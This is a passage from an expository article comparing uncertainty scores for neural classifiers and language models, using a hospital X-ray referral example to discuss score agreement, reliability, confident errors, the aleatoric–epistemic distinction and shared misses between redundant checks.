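With 1,000 questions, each top-10% list would contain 100 questions, and the three pairs would share 24, 15 and 37 of them. Two unrelated scores would share 15 or more about 6% of the time, so the lowest overlap could be due to chance. The longer lists make that unlikely, because unrelated scores would hardly ever share 27% of 200 questions. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.15, 0.05 and 0.30 for the three pairs of top-10% lists. If the hospital replaced one of these scores with another, it would refer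 mostly different questions.

Semantic entropy overlaps less with the graph score than P(true) does, which is odd because semantic entropy and the graph score both depend on sampled answers. Ties may be part of the reason. If the model gives the same answer every time to most of the questions, those questions all have a semantic entropy of zero, and their order in the file may determine which ones are included in the list. But Chen and colleagues give no intervals for these figures, which come from one model and one set of questions, so the order of the three pairs may differ for other models or questions.

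### Scores built from the same evidence

Other scores for text agree much more closely. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* compared 46 scores on four data sets and three models. It defines a hallucination as a statement not supported by the documents supplied to the model or by the knowledge the model should have from training. The researchers took the seven scores that detected hallucinations best on average and measured how similarly they ranked the same responses.

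Three of the seven measures had Spearman correlations of at least 0.78 with one another, and all three start from token probabilities. One is plain sequence probability. Claim-conditioned probability also considers whether the alternative tokens would have changed the meaning of a claim. CocoaMSP adjusts the sequence probability by how much other sampled answers differ in meaning. Eccentricity, a graph-based score of how far sampled answers spread apart, was only weakly correlated with the others.

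CocoaMSP needs several extra answers and a model to compare them, while sequence probability needs only the original answer. The hospital could therefore pay more for CocoaMSP and get much the same ranking. It also couldn't treat agreement among these three scores as three independent pieces of evidence.

In *How Uncertain Is the Grade?*, fourteen language models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, each marked every student answer five times. Four uncertainty measures used only the marks, and others used the similarity of the five written explanations. The measures that used only marks correlated strongly with one another, as did those that calculated the similarity of explanations in the same way. Average correlations were generally above 0.5 and varied little between models and questions.

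The agreement among the four mark-based scores follows almost directly from their formulas, because all four depend only on how the five marks divide:

| Division of the five marks | Number of different marks | One minus the largest share | One minus the gap between the two largest shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4–1 | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.50 |
| 3–2 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
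| 3–1–1 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 2–2–1 | 3 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.05 |
| 2–1–1–1 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.33 |
| 1–1–1–1–1 | 5 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.61 |

The four scores can still disagree. A 3–2 split among five marks is more uncertain than a 3–1–1 split when measured by the gap between the two largest shares, but less uncertain when measured by entropy. If a model gives the same wrong mark five times, however, uncertainty is at its minimum on all four scores.

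On average, the mark-based scores detected wrong marks better than the explanation-based ones did, and entropy was the best mark-based score. But for the most accurate model, Gemini 3 Flash, the similarity of its explanations was the better signal on the two public data sets. The researchers attribute this to its explanations being more coherent and informative. A hospital that upgraded its model might therefore also have to change its uncertainty score.

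### Stated confidence and token probabilities

Many commercial services don't show token probabilities, so their users may have to rely on the confidence a model states. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stated confidence matches the model's own probabilities in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models answered questions with fixed options and rated their confidence from 0 to 10, and the study compared each rating with the probability of the chosen option.

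The averages of the two numbers for each combination of task, model and prompt had a Pearson correlation of 0.48. Within a combination, the correlation between the two numbers across individual answers was only 0.135 on average. As with the mix of adults' and children's X-rays, differences between groups produced most of the apparent agreement. Referral depends on individual answers, so 0.135 is the relevant figure.

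Zhang and colleagues trace much of the weak agreement to scores that hardly vary. Smaller base models often gave a confidence of 8 or 10 whatever the question. In larger models trained further to follow instructions, the probabilities were often close to 1. When stated confidence varied more, it correlated more strongly with the probabilities, but the average difference between the two was also larger. Most of this evidence comes from comparing existing models, but the researchers also varied the example ratings in the prompt. Identical example ratings tended to make the model's ratings bunch together, which weakened the correlation, while slightly different ones worked better.

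*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, trained to follow instructions, stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

Such ties can hide agreement between two measures. Suppose the hospital's model states full confidence in 900 of 1,000 answers, and the other 100 have the lowest token probabilities. A list of the 200 least confident answers would include those 100 and another 100 picked arbitrarily from the 900 tied answers, as with the tied X-rays earlier. It would share about 111 answers, or 56%, with the list of the 200 lowest token probabilities, even though the two scores never rank any two answers in opposite orders.

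The wording of the prompt also affects stated confidence. When Zhang and colleagues put criticism, approval or an irrelevant remark before the question, stated confidence rose and its correlation with token probabilities fell. Asking the model to reflect the probabilities in its final layer made no significant difference.

For translation, the correlation falls almost to zero. Marashian and colleagues asked two open models, Llama3-70B and Aya23, to rate the words or tokens in their own translations from English into five languages. They did not tell either model that the translations were its own. Human annotators had marked about one token in twenty as wrong.

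F1 measures error detection by combining the share of flagged tokens that are wrong with the share of wrong tokens that are flagged. Scores based on probabilities had an average F1 of 0.12 to 0.13, and five ways of asking the model for its confidence averaged 0.10 to 0.17. Flagging tokens at random would have given 0.04 to 0.06, so both types of score found some errors, though not many. The two types were nearly uncorrelated. They may be finding different errors, but the correlation can't show this because it depends mostly on the 95% of tokens that were correct.

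*Oops, Wait* (2026) studied reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering. In every model it tested, it found a strong positive correlation between stated confidence and a measure based on token probabilities. That measure is the summed probability of tokens that tend to accompany right answers minus the summed probability of tokens that tend to accompany wrong ones. Because the measure already uses information about correctness, the result doesn't show that stated confidence tracks an ordinary sequence probability.

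Researchers have not settled whether a model's stated confidence or its token probabilities are more reliable. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) cites earlier work that favours stated confidence and other work that favours token probabilities on less common questions. It shows that which score is better can change with the method of measurement, even when the answers stay the same.

### Consistency and truth

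Chen and colleagues argue that the usual scores for language models measure only how consistent a model's output is, and that a consistent answer can be false. They consider this the main problem, more fundamental than disagreement between scores. Semantic entropy sorts answers into clusters, and the graph score does something similar without strict boundaries. Both measure how closely the answers group together, not whether they are correct. If the model confuses the patient's pacemaker with an earlier operation and answers "2016" every time, the semantic entropy is zero, even if the record clearly gives 2019.

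For scores based on sampled answers, this follows from the formulas, which don't use the correct answer. The case against P(true) is weaker. Chen and colleagues plotted the model's internal states while it judged its own answers, and found that the states with a high P(true) formed a separate cluster. But the model computes P(true) from those states, so we should expect some separation. The plot doesn't rule out that the states also contain information about whether the answer is true.

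The low overlap between the three scores also does not fit the argument well, because scores that measured the same kind of consistency should select similar questions. The three may measure different kinds, or some may be very noisy. Chen and colleagues point out that such scores change with the number of sampled answers, the wording of the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. At a temperature of zero the model gives the same answer every time, so a score based on differences between answers carries no information.

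Chen and colleagues consider the objection that an uncertainty score is supposed to describe the model's belief. On this view, if the training data led the model to a firm but false belief, a good score should show high confidence, and the fault lies with the training. They accept that such a score is useful for studying models, but reply that an accurate report of a false belief does not help a user who wants to catch errors.

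To examine how common these confident errors are, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) first collected questions that a model consistently answered correctly, then asked them again after a short introduction, such as a child's request for help with a school project. The model now got some of them wrong, although it could evidently produce the correct answer.

Researchers measured certainty by the probability of the answer's first token, by the gap in probability between that token and the next most likely one, and by semantic entropy. For each measure, they chose the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, but 10% to 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. *HACK* (2025) found 9% to 43% with a wider range of prompts.

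Instruction training seems to increase the certainty of wrong answers. With one version of Mistral, about 20% of the wrong answers had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. With the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9. Wrong answers from Gemma-2-27B had similar or slightly higher certainty compared with those from the smaller 9-billion-parameter version.

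Some of these errors also recur across prompts. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors a Llama model made on trivia questions after two different introductions. When confidence was measured by token probability, the two sets of errors had a Jaccard similarity of 27%, compared with 3.6% for random sets of wrong answers of the same size. With semantic entropy, the figures were 17% and 2.7%. Rephrasing a question and asking again would therefore miss many of these errors.

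The percentages cover only errors on questions the model can answer correctly in another context, not errors from missing knowledge. They also describe each measure separately, so they don't show how many errors all three miss.

*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. With five sampled answers per question, the AUROC for detecting wrong answers was only 0.58. Probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal states, reached 0.77 to 0.92. The model's internal states therefore contained information about correctness that the variation between its answers mostly did not reflect. TruthfulQA is a deliberately hard test for semantic entropy, because models learn these misconceptions from human text and repeat them confidently.

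### Where the scores do find errors

Consistency has some connection to truth, because these scores detect errors better than chance on some tasks. In the comparison of 46 scores, every family of scores had an average AUROC above 0.5, the chance level, on short factual questions. The averages were closer to 0.5 when the task was to spot statements that the supplied documents didn't support.

This difference makes sense. A model that lacks a fact may guess a different answer each time, so inconsistency is a sign of error. But a model can also consistently repeat a true statement that the documents don't support. The hospital's question about the pacemaker depends on the patient's record, so it resembles the harder task.

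A score that works for one model can also fail for another. On the task with supplied documents, sequence probability had an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.75 for Mistral in each of five groups of responses sorted by length. For both Llama models, its AUROC was near or below chance.

Because of this variation, a score that does well on one data set may do badly on another. The researchers ranked all the scores by AUROC for each combination of data set and model, then compared the rankings. When they kept the model and changed the data set, the average Kendall's tau was 0.09 to 0.13, which means that a score that beats another on one data set also beats it on a second only about 55% of the time. When they kept the data set and changed the model, tau was 0.71 for long factual answers, 0.66 for short ones, 0.34 for the supplied documents and 0.30 for questions about things that don't exist.

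These taus compare how useful the scores are, whereas the correlation of 0.78 compares how they rank individual responses. Two scores can rank responses almost identically and still swap places in a table of AUROCs, because a tiny difference in AUROC may be enough to change their order.

The lowest rankings varied less. The distance-based Mahalanobis score was among the worst five in 10 of the 12 combinations. The researchers suggest that a hallucinated response may look typical because the same model wrote it. The score had a similar weakness with photographs, where it detected corrupted images but not errors on clean ones.

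In *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?*, Kumar, Ozaki and colleagues (2026) tested six specialised parsers, which convert sentences into diagrams of their meaning, because general language models did very badly at this task. Correlations among twelve graph-based scores were mostly above 0.87, but correlations between those scores and one based on word overlap ranged from −0.16 to 0.31.

However, these correlations changed when the researchers used a different measure of parsing quality. Comparing the uncertainty of individual sentences would avoid this, because the scores don't depend on parsing quality. The correlations seem to show that the graph-based scores were useful with the same parsers and numbers of candidate diagrams. But when the parsers produced ten candidates instead of three, one graph-based score became much less useful, while word overlap became slightly more useful.

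Chen and colleagues also question how studies decide whether a free-form answer is correct. Many studies use another language model as the judge, and a biased judge could distort their comparisons. The comparison of 46 scores used a language model to judge three of its four data sets. Its conclusions hardly changed when the researchers tried a second judge, even for long answers, which the two judges rated differently.

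A more serious limitation is that all three models are small and date from 2023, because the data set with supplied documents has human labels only for responses from a fixed group of older models. For current models, the AUROCs may differ and a different score may perform best.

Chen and colleagues argue that averages are high because most errors are easy to detect, while confident ones go undetected. Even a good AUROC wouldn't fully answer this objection. Suppose the hospital's language model gives 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones. If 40 of the wrong answers have higher uncertainty scores than every right answer, and the other 10 have lower scores than every right answer, the AUROC is 0.80. Referring the 40 answers with the highest scores would catch most of the errors, but to catch any of the other 10, the hospital would also have to refer all 950 right answers.

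## Finding out why two scores disagree

Suppose two of the hospital's uncertainty scores have a rank correlation of only 0.30. Random noise or a badly chosen setting could explain that. The scores might also respond to different kinds of uncertainty, which would be good news, or one of them might not work. Four tests can distinguish these cases. The hospital should run them in the order below, because a noisy or badly configured score gives misleading results in every later test.

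### Repeat each score with new random draws

Dropout and ensemble scores depend partly on chance, so the hospital should compute each score twice on the same X-rays, with fresh randomness each time. The correlation between a score's two sets of results measures its reliability.

Spearman, the psychologist behind Spearman's rho, worked out how much noise lowers the correlation between two measurements:

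r_observed = r_true × √(reliability_a × reliability_b)

The formula treats each score as a stable part plus independent noise. The noise increases each score's variance without changing their covariance, so it lowers the correlation between them. If the stable parts of two scores have a correlation of 0.9 and the reliabilities are 0.6 and 0.7, the hospital will see a correlation of 0.9 × √(0.6 × 0.7), or about 0.58. At those reliabilities, even two scores with identical stable parts would have a correlation of only about 0.65.

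The hospital can also use the formula to estimate the true correlation from the observed one. With the same reliabilities, an observed correlation of 0.30 corresponds to a true one of about 0.46, so noise accounts for only part of the disagreement. The formula is exact for Pearson correlation and a fair approximation for rank correlation, provided the noise in the two scores is independent. Two statistics computed from the same 20 dropout runs share their noise, which can raise their correlation instead of lowering it.

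Softmax confidence and a distance-based score from one fixed network involve no random draws, so this kind of noise can't explain why they disagree about the woman with the metal rod. But when a comparison uses extra copies of the network, random variation in training is part of the noise, and the hospital has to retrain the networks to measure it.

The number of dropout runs or networks needed depends on how much the true spread differs between X-rays. The table gives the approximate reliability (on a log scale) when about two thirds of the X-rays have a true spread within a given factor of the median. These figures assume that the score is the standard deviation across runs and that the outputs for any one X-ray are roughly bell-shaped.

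| Runs or networks | Within a factor of 1.28 | Within a factor of 1.65 | Within a factor of 2.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 50 | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On these figures, twenty dropout runs are a reasonable minimum, but five networks often aren't enough. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) used those numbers for two of the methods it compared. In the middle column, the measured correlation between those two methods could not exceed √(0.90 × 0.61) = 0.74, even if their underlying scores agreed perfectly.

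The hospital can use a pilot to work out how many more runs it needs. If one batch has reliability R, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of kR / (1 + (k − 1)R) for a batch k times as large. If two batches of ten dropout runs have a correlation of 0.6, each batch would need 60 runs to raise it to 0.9. Training six times as many networks is usually too expensive, so for an ensemble it makes more sense to measure the reliability and correct the correlation between the two scores for it.

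If the corrected correlation is close to 1, the two scores were measuring the same thing and the hospital only needs more runs. If it stays low, something other than too few runs is causing the disagreement.

### Check the settings

The dropout rate is an obvious possible cause, since changing it in Saran and colleagues' DNA networks raised the typical score by a factor of thousands. The hospital can compute the dropout score at rates of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. If those three versions agree with one another no better than they agree with the other score, the hospital can conclude little about dropout as a method from the low correlation.

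The equivalent check for a distance-based score is to compute it with features from an early, a middle and a late layer. If the metal rod shows up only in the early-layer features, the distance to the training data can rank inputs quite differently depending on the layer.

Temperature is easier to overlook. Developers often divide a classifier's logits by a constant, the temperature, to improve its calibration. This doesn't change how inputs rank by softmax confidence when there are two classes, but it can when there are three or more. Take one image with logits of (10, 9.8, 0) and another with (1, 0, 0). At a temperature of 1, their confidences are 0.55 and 0.58, so the first image is more uncertain. At a temperature of 2, they are 0.52 and 0.45, so the second is more uncertain. Changing the temperature can also improve one measure of performance while worsening another. In networks that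 labelled the emotions in Reddit comments, Inoshita and Ueno found that rescaling moved calibration and closeness to the annotators' votes in opposite directions.

Two scores can also disagree because they use different summary statistics. Several published scores are variants of mutual information that swap the two arguments of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) shows that some of them can become infinite. Suppose one network gives an X-ray probabilities of (1, 0) after rounding, and another gives (0.9, 0.1). Ordinary mutual information is 0.036, which is very low. The "reverse" version is infinite, because the first network gives zero probability to a class that has a positive probability in the average. Rounding that one probability to zero therefore moves the X-ray to the top of a list ranked by uncertainty.

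When a network labels every pixel, researchers also have to combine thousands of pixel scores into one score per image. Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *VALUES*, found that adding up the pixel scores mostly measured the object's size, as the throat tumour results would suggest. They also criticise an earlier study that compared scores averaged over the whole image with one that didn't need combining, because readers can't tell whether that one was better or the averaging made the others worse.

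If a sensible change of setting raises the correlation from 0.30 to 0.70, the low correlation came from the original setting. The hospital should then choose the setting that best detects errors on separate validation data, not the one that makes the scores agree, since that would only hide the problem.

### Add one known source of uncertainty at a time

Scores that still disagree may be responding to different things. The hospital can alter cases to add uncertainty from a known cause and see which score rises. Each score's AUROC measures how well it separates the altered cases from comparable unaltered ones.

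To create aleatoric uncertainty, the hospital could take all training X-rays of patients who were lying down, relabel each one by coin toss, and retrain the model. Average member entropy should rise for new X-rays of this type, while mutual information and distance should stay the same.

Leaving a class out of the training data creates epistemic uncertainty about that class. The hospital's data has only two classes, so the hospital would instead remove a visible subgroup, such as every X-ray with a pacemaker, retrain the network, and test it on the removed X-rays. This time mutual information and distance should rise.

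Corrupted images are harder to interpret. Blur hides signs of pneumonia and also makes an image unlike the training data, so both kinds of score can go up. A second network trained on equally blurred images helps to separate the two effects. Blurred images resemble that network's training data, so any remaining uncertainty comes from the lost detail.

If one score responds only to the scrambled labels and the other only to the pacemakers, they disagree because they measure different kinds of uncertainty, and the hospital may want both. A score that responds to neither has probably failed. If both scores respond about equally to everything, neither is specific to one kind of uncertainty, even if its name suggests otherwise.

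Kahl and colleagues ran tests of this kind on three sets of images. The simplest set contained artificial spheres and cubes. Three simulated annotators outlined the blurred edges differently, and the unfamiliar cases had changes of colour, shape or position. On this set, as theory predicts, average member entropy tracked the ambiguity of the edges and mutual information did not.

Results on real images were less clear-cut. For lung nodules that four people had each outlined, the scores meant to be epistemic often tracked the annotators' disagreement too. For street scenes, the researchers randomly swapped some labels in images from a computer game and used real photographs as the unfamiliar cases. Aleatoric scores generally tracked the swapped labels better than epistemic scores did, but how well varied greatly between types of model. Epistemic scores were best at detecting unfamiliar images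 on all three sets, and their advantage grew when the familiar images were more ambiguous.

These tests also came close to settling a disagreement about a popular method that runs a network on several altered copies of the same image and measures how much the outputs vary. Two widely cited studies had claimed that this variation captures aleatoric uncertainty, and a later one claimed that it captures epistemic uncertainty, but none of them tested the claim. Kahl and colleagues found that the method's mutual information behaved much like an ensemble's, which supports the epistemic interpretation.

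If several people have labelled the same cases, the hospital can use their disagreement instead of scrambling labels. Inoshita and Ueno compared average member entropy with annotator disagreement across 23 emotions. When they trained on the annotators' votes, the rank correlation was 0.25 for dropout, 0.29 for an ensemble and 0.49 for their own method. With only 23 emotions, the 95% interval for their method ran from 0.10 to 0.78, so even the highest correlation may be weak.

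### Compare each score with actual errors

A score can pass all of these tests and still be useless for referral. The hospital therefore needs to measure how well each score separates wrong labels from right ones, by computing its AUROC on the same X-rays. A useless score should have an AUROC near 0.5, but how near depends on the sample size. With 50 errors among 1,000 X-rays, chance alone can put it anywhere from about 0.42 to 0.58. With 400 errors among 8,000, the range is about 0.47 to 0.53.

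If one score reaches 0.80 and the other 0.51, their disagreement needs no deeper explanation. This was the case for the ensemble that Saran and colleagues trained on cell data, which made hardly any errors on the cells it was most uncertain about. If a score is meant for unfamiliar inputs, the hospital should judge it on the pacemaker X-rays instead.

Researchers also can't know in advance which kind of uncertainty will best predict errors. Kahl and colleagues expected predictive entropy to do best, since errors arise from both ambiguity and ignorance. It did better than average on familiar images, but epistemic scores did better still on the lung scans. Aleatoric scores did better still on the street scenes, perhaps because the swapped labels there covered large areas.

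### Which scores ought to agree

Psychologists faced the same problem with anxiety questionnaires, which have no answer key to show whether they measure anxiety. In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed two requirements. Different measures of the same thing should agree (convergent validity), and measures of different things should not agree too closely (discriminant validity). To check both, they measured several traits by several methods and put all the correlations in one matrix.

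The hospital could do this with two kinds of uncertainty and two methods. In the invented matrix below, the figures in brackets are reliabilities.

| | Ensemble, average entropy | Ensemble, mutual information | Dropout, average entropy | Dropout, mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average entropy | (0.90) | | | |
| Ensemble, mutual information | 0.80 | (0.80) | | |
| Dropout, average entropy | 0.75 | 0.48 | (0.95) | |
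| Dropout, mutual information | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.82 | (0.85) |

The two average entropies have a correlation of 0.75, which is reasonable evidence that they measure the same thing. The two versions of mutual information have a correlation of only 0.45. Correcting for noise raises that only to 0.55, so noise isn't the main reason they disagree.

Dropout's mutual information correlates slightly more with the ensemble's average entropy (0.50) than with the ensemble's mutual information (0.45), and its correlation with dropout's own average entropy is 0.82. The prediction method therefore affects the scores more than the kind of uncertainty they are supposed to measure. A hospital with these results could not claim that either mutual information score is a working measure of epistemic uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues also found correlations of 0.82 or higher between the two parts of the entropy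 in real networks.

Discriminant validity doesn't require a correlation of zero, because the two kinds of uncertainty are themselves somewhat correlated. The matrix shows why a single low correlation is hard to interpret. Softmax confidence and a distance-based score differ both in what they are supposed to measure and in how they measure it. Either difference could lower the correlation between them, and only further scores can separate the two effects.

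### Whether "epistemic" scores have a common target

The matrix is based on the assumption that all epistemic scores are meant to measure the same thing. Several recent papers reject this assumption. If they are right, two epistemic scores can disagree without either being faulty.

*Unified Uncertainty Calibration* (2023) presents four different measures as estimates of epistemic uncertainty: the largest logit, the Mahalanobis distance, the distance to nearest neighbours and the variance across predictions. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), Bickford Smith and colleagues object that researchers have defined the term by density, by information and by variance, which are different quantities. They argue that people want to express more with the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty than two concepts can cover, including how uncertain a model is, how well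 it predicts, how much new data would help and how noisy the data are.

They also question mutual information. With a finite data set, it only estimates how much a model's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data, though it is often taken as the actual amount. In very simple models, where they could calculate the right answer, the estimate was sometimes far off. Some earlier results even suggest that treating all the uncertainty as reducible would have been more accurate. Mutual information is still good for choosing which examples to label next, and in their experiments it worked better for this than predictive entropy. Their explanation is that it tracks what the model's parameters would learn from the next example better than it tracks the effect of unlimited data.

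Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, proves that mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, contradicts the usual definition, "removable with more training data". A version of the argument applies to the hospital. Suppose that a certain shadow means pneumonia in every child or in none, that both are equally likely, and that X-rays of adults contain no clue as to which. For a child with the shadow, mutual information is ln 2, the maximum for two classes, so all the uncertainty counts as epistemic. But a million more X-rays of adults would not reduce it, so by the usual definition it isn't epistemic, even though one labelled X-ray of a child with the shadow would remove it completely.

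Young accepts that this uncertainty can still be called "epistemic" if "more data" includes data on children. But whether uncertainty is reducible then depends on which data the hospital can collect, and epistemic uncertainty splits into a part that more of the same data would remove and a part that needs a new source. An archive with no children is an extreme case, but including a few doesn't help much. If one image in 10,000 shows such a child, the archive needs thousands of images before the uncertainty falls appreciably.

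Deep ensembles fare worse in Young's analysis. Young proves that, in one training regime, the members' disagreement shrinks to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty does not change. In another, where the networks fit their training data exactly, the variance between them is proportional to the square of a setting that controls their random starting weights. Doubling that setting would quadruple every score without any change in the data. The cases would keep the same ranking, but a fixed referral threshold would have to be reset. Ordinary ensembles lie somewhere between these two regimes, so the proofs warn about what disagreement can reflect but do not predict how a given network will behave.

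Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) make a related complaint in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*. They argue that different methods capture different sources of variation between models, and that none accounts for bias, the error that all the models share. Unnoticed bias makes the aleatoric estimate too high and the epistemic one too low. Alamri and colleagues describe a test by Wizgall and colleagues (2026), who generated artificial targets for real data so that they knew the true uncertainty. Existing methods, including dropout and deep ensembles, followed the variance but hardly responded to the bias. Alamri and colleagues don't count this as a failure because they see bias as a mismatch with reality, not a form of uncertainty, but that distinction may not matter to a hospital whose five networks all make the same mistake.

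Some critics want more than two categories. In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large Language Model Agents* (2025), Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci consider the split too limited for a system that talks with its user. In *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026), Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando would add uncertainty about the domain as a third source.

Some researchers defend the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, made the standard case that safety requirements are among the reasons to distinguish the two. More recently, according to Alamri and colleagues, Sale and colleagues (2026) have argued that the distinction is sound and the problem is the mathematics now used to express it. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing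 Reliable LLMs* (2025) keeps the distinction but concludes that it holds only within a given model. Its example is a coin toss, which is a matter of chance until someone knows the coin's exact physical state. Gruber and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning*, similarly write that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what counts as knowledge.

The defenders have a point that the concept is useful, since the split was meant to help determine, roughly, whether a patient needs a radiologist or a different test. But the critics seem right about the scores. A score called "epistemic" isn't guaranteed to measure what that decision requires, and two such scores may not measure the same thing. The hospital shouldn't expect scores to agree because they share a label, or take disagreement as proof of a fault.

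Bickford Smith and colleagues propose starting from the decision instead, and defining uncertainty as the loss a decision-maker should expect from the best available choice, given the model's probabilities. This uncertainty is the variance when the loss is squared error, and the entropy when the loss is a logarithmic penalty.

Applying this to the hospital can change the ranking a good deal. Suppose that missing a case of pneumonia is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and that the system picks the label with the lower expected loss. If the probability of pneumonia is p, the expected loss is 10p for "no pneumonia" and 1 − p for "pneumonia", and the uncertainty is the smaller of the two. An X-ray with p = 0.5 scores 0.50, while one with p = 0.09 scores 0.90 and should reach the radiologist first, even though its softmax confidence is high, at 0.91. This score still depends on the network's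 own probabilities, so if the 9% is wrong, the ranking can be wrong too.

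## Testing whether the scores miss the same errors

A second uncertainty score makes the hospital safer only if it catches errors that the first one misses. If every score in use gives an error low uncertainty, that error is a shared miss, and it goes into the patient's record without a radiologist seeing the X-ray. The correlation between two scores over all cases is a very poor guide to the number of shared misses.

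Suppose the hospital tests two scores on 10,000 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses, of which the network gets 200 wrong. Each score refers 1,000 X-rays and catches 120 of the errors, so each misses 80. The other 880 referrals from each score are false alarms, where the network was right. If the false alarms are independent, the two scores would share about 79 of them (880 × 880 / 9,800).

The hospital refers an X-ray if either score flags it. If the misses are independent, both scores miss 40% × 40% = 16% of the 200 errors, so 32 get through and the hospital catches 168. If the scores instead share 70 of their 80 misses, the hospital catches only 130, ten more than with one score. The table also includes the two extremes.

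| Shared misses | Errors caught by either flag | X-rays referred | Correlation between the flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 1,881 | 0.02 |
| 32 (independent) | 168 | 1,849 | 0.06 |
| 70 | 130 | 1,811 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 120 | 1,801 | 0.11 |

Over that whole range, the correlation rises only from 0.02 to 0.11, because it depends mostly on the 9,800 right answers. (When both scores refer the same number of cases, it equals kappa.)

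False alarms affect the correlation between the scores' flags far more than shared misses do. If both scores flagged the same 880 right answers and their misses were independent, the correlation would be 0.95, but they would share only 32 misses. The hospital would be safer with those scores than with two that share 70 misses but whose flags have a correlation of 0.10. Its radiologist would also have only 1,048 X-rays to read.

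### Giving one score the same number of referrals

Referring every X-ray that either score flags nearly doubles the radiologist's work, so the fair comparison is with a single score whose threshold the hospital lowers until it also refers about 1,850 X-rays. The number of errors this catches depends on the score. It would be about 149 in a simple model where the score's values for right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width.

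The second score is worth having if the two scores miss errors independently, because together they catch 168. With 70 shared misses they catch only 130, and the hospital would do better to drop one score and refer more cases with the other. In this example, the two options catch the same number of errors at about 51 shared misses.

The hospital can also check how the second score performs on the 9,000 X-rays that the first doesn't flag. The model is wrong on 80 of these. If the two scores' misses are independent, the second score flags 849 of the 9,000, including 48 of the errors. If the scores share 70 misses, it flags 811, including 10 errors, while 811 X-rays chosen at random would include about 7. A score that does well on the full test set can therefore be almost useless as a second check.

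*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) defines redundancy effectiveness for programs that vote on an answer as the gain from voting divided by the gain expected if the programs failed independently. The same calculation can be applied to the scores with 70 shared misses. Combining them catches 10 more errors, which is 21% of the 48 expected if their misses were independent.

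The number of shared misses varies partly by chance. If two independent scores each miss 80 of 200 errors, they will usually share between 25 and 39 misses, so 70 is far outside the range. If they each miss 20 of one week's 50 errors, the range is about 5 to 11.

The radiologist's readings of referred X-rays can't provide this count, because the shared misses are all among the unreferred ones. The hospital also has to confirm the diagnosis for a random sample of unreferred X-rays. In the example, about 0.4% of these have a wrong diagnosis if the misses are independent, and about 0.9% if the scores share 70 misses. A sample of 1,000 would contain about 4 errors in the first case and 9 in the second, too small a difference to distinguish the two reliably. A sample of 4,000 would contain about 16 or 34, a clearer difference.

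### The precedent in redundant software

Engineers met this problem when they tried to make software safer by having separate teams write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, the teams work from one specification, their programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The Swedish railways used two programs to control signals around Gothenburg, and switched the lights to red whenever the programs gave different results. This doesn't protect against a mistake that both programs make, because their results still match.

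Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, point out that some earlier experiments counted an output as correct whenever the programs agreed, which hid any error the programs shared. They therefore compared every output with that of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and every program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran a million more. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, including two tests on which eight failed. If the failures had been independent, there would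 have been about 126 such tests.

The shared faults came from subtle misunderstandings. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact mathematics but not in a computer's rounded arithmetic. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that the angle can also be 180 degrees. That omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. The shared faults appeared at both universities, so drawing programs from different universities didn't prevent them.

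The experiment covered one small program written by students, and Knight and Leveson were careful not to conclude that redundancy is useless. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, report that groups of three programs from the experiment, deciding by majority, were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs, but some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. An average gain therefore doesn't guarantee a gain from any particular combination, including a hospital's two scores.

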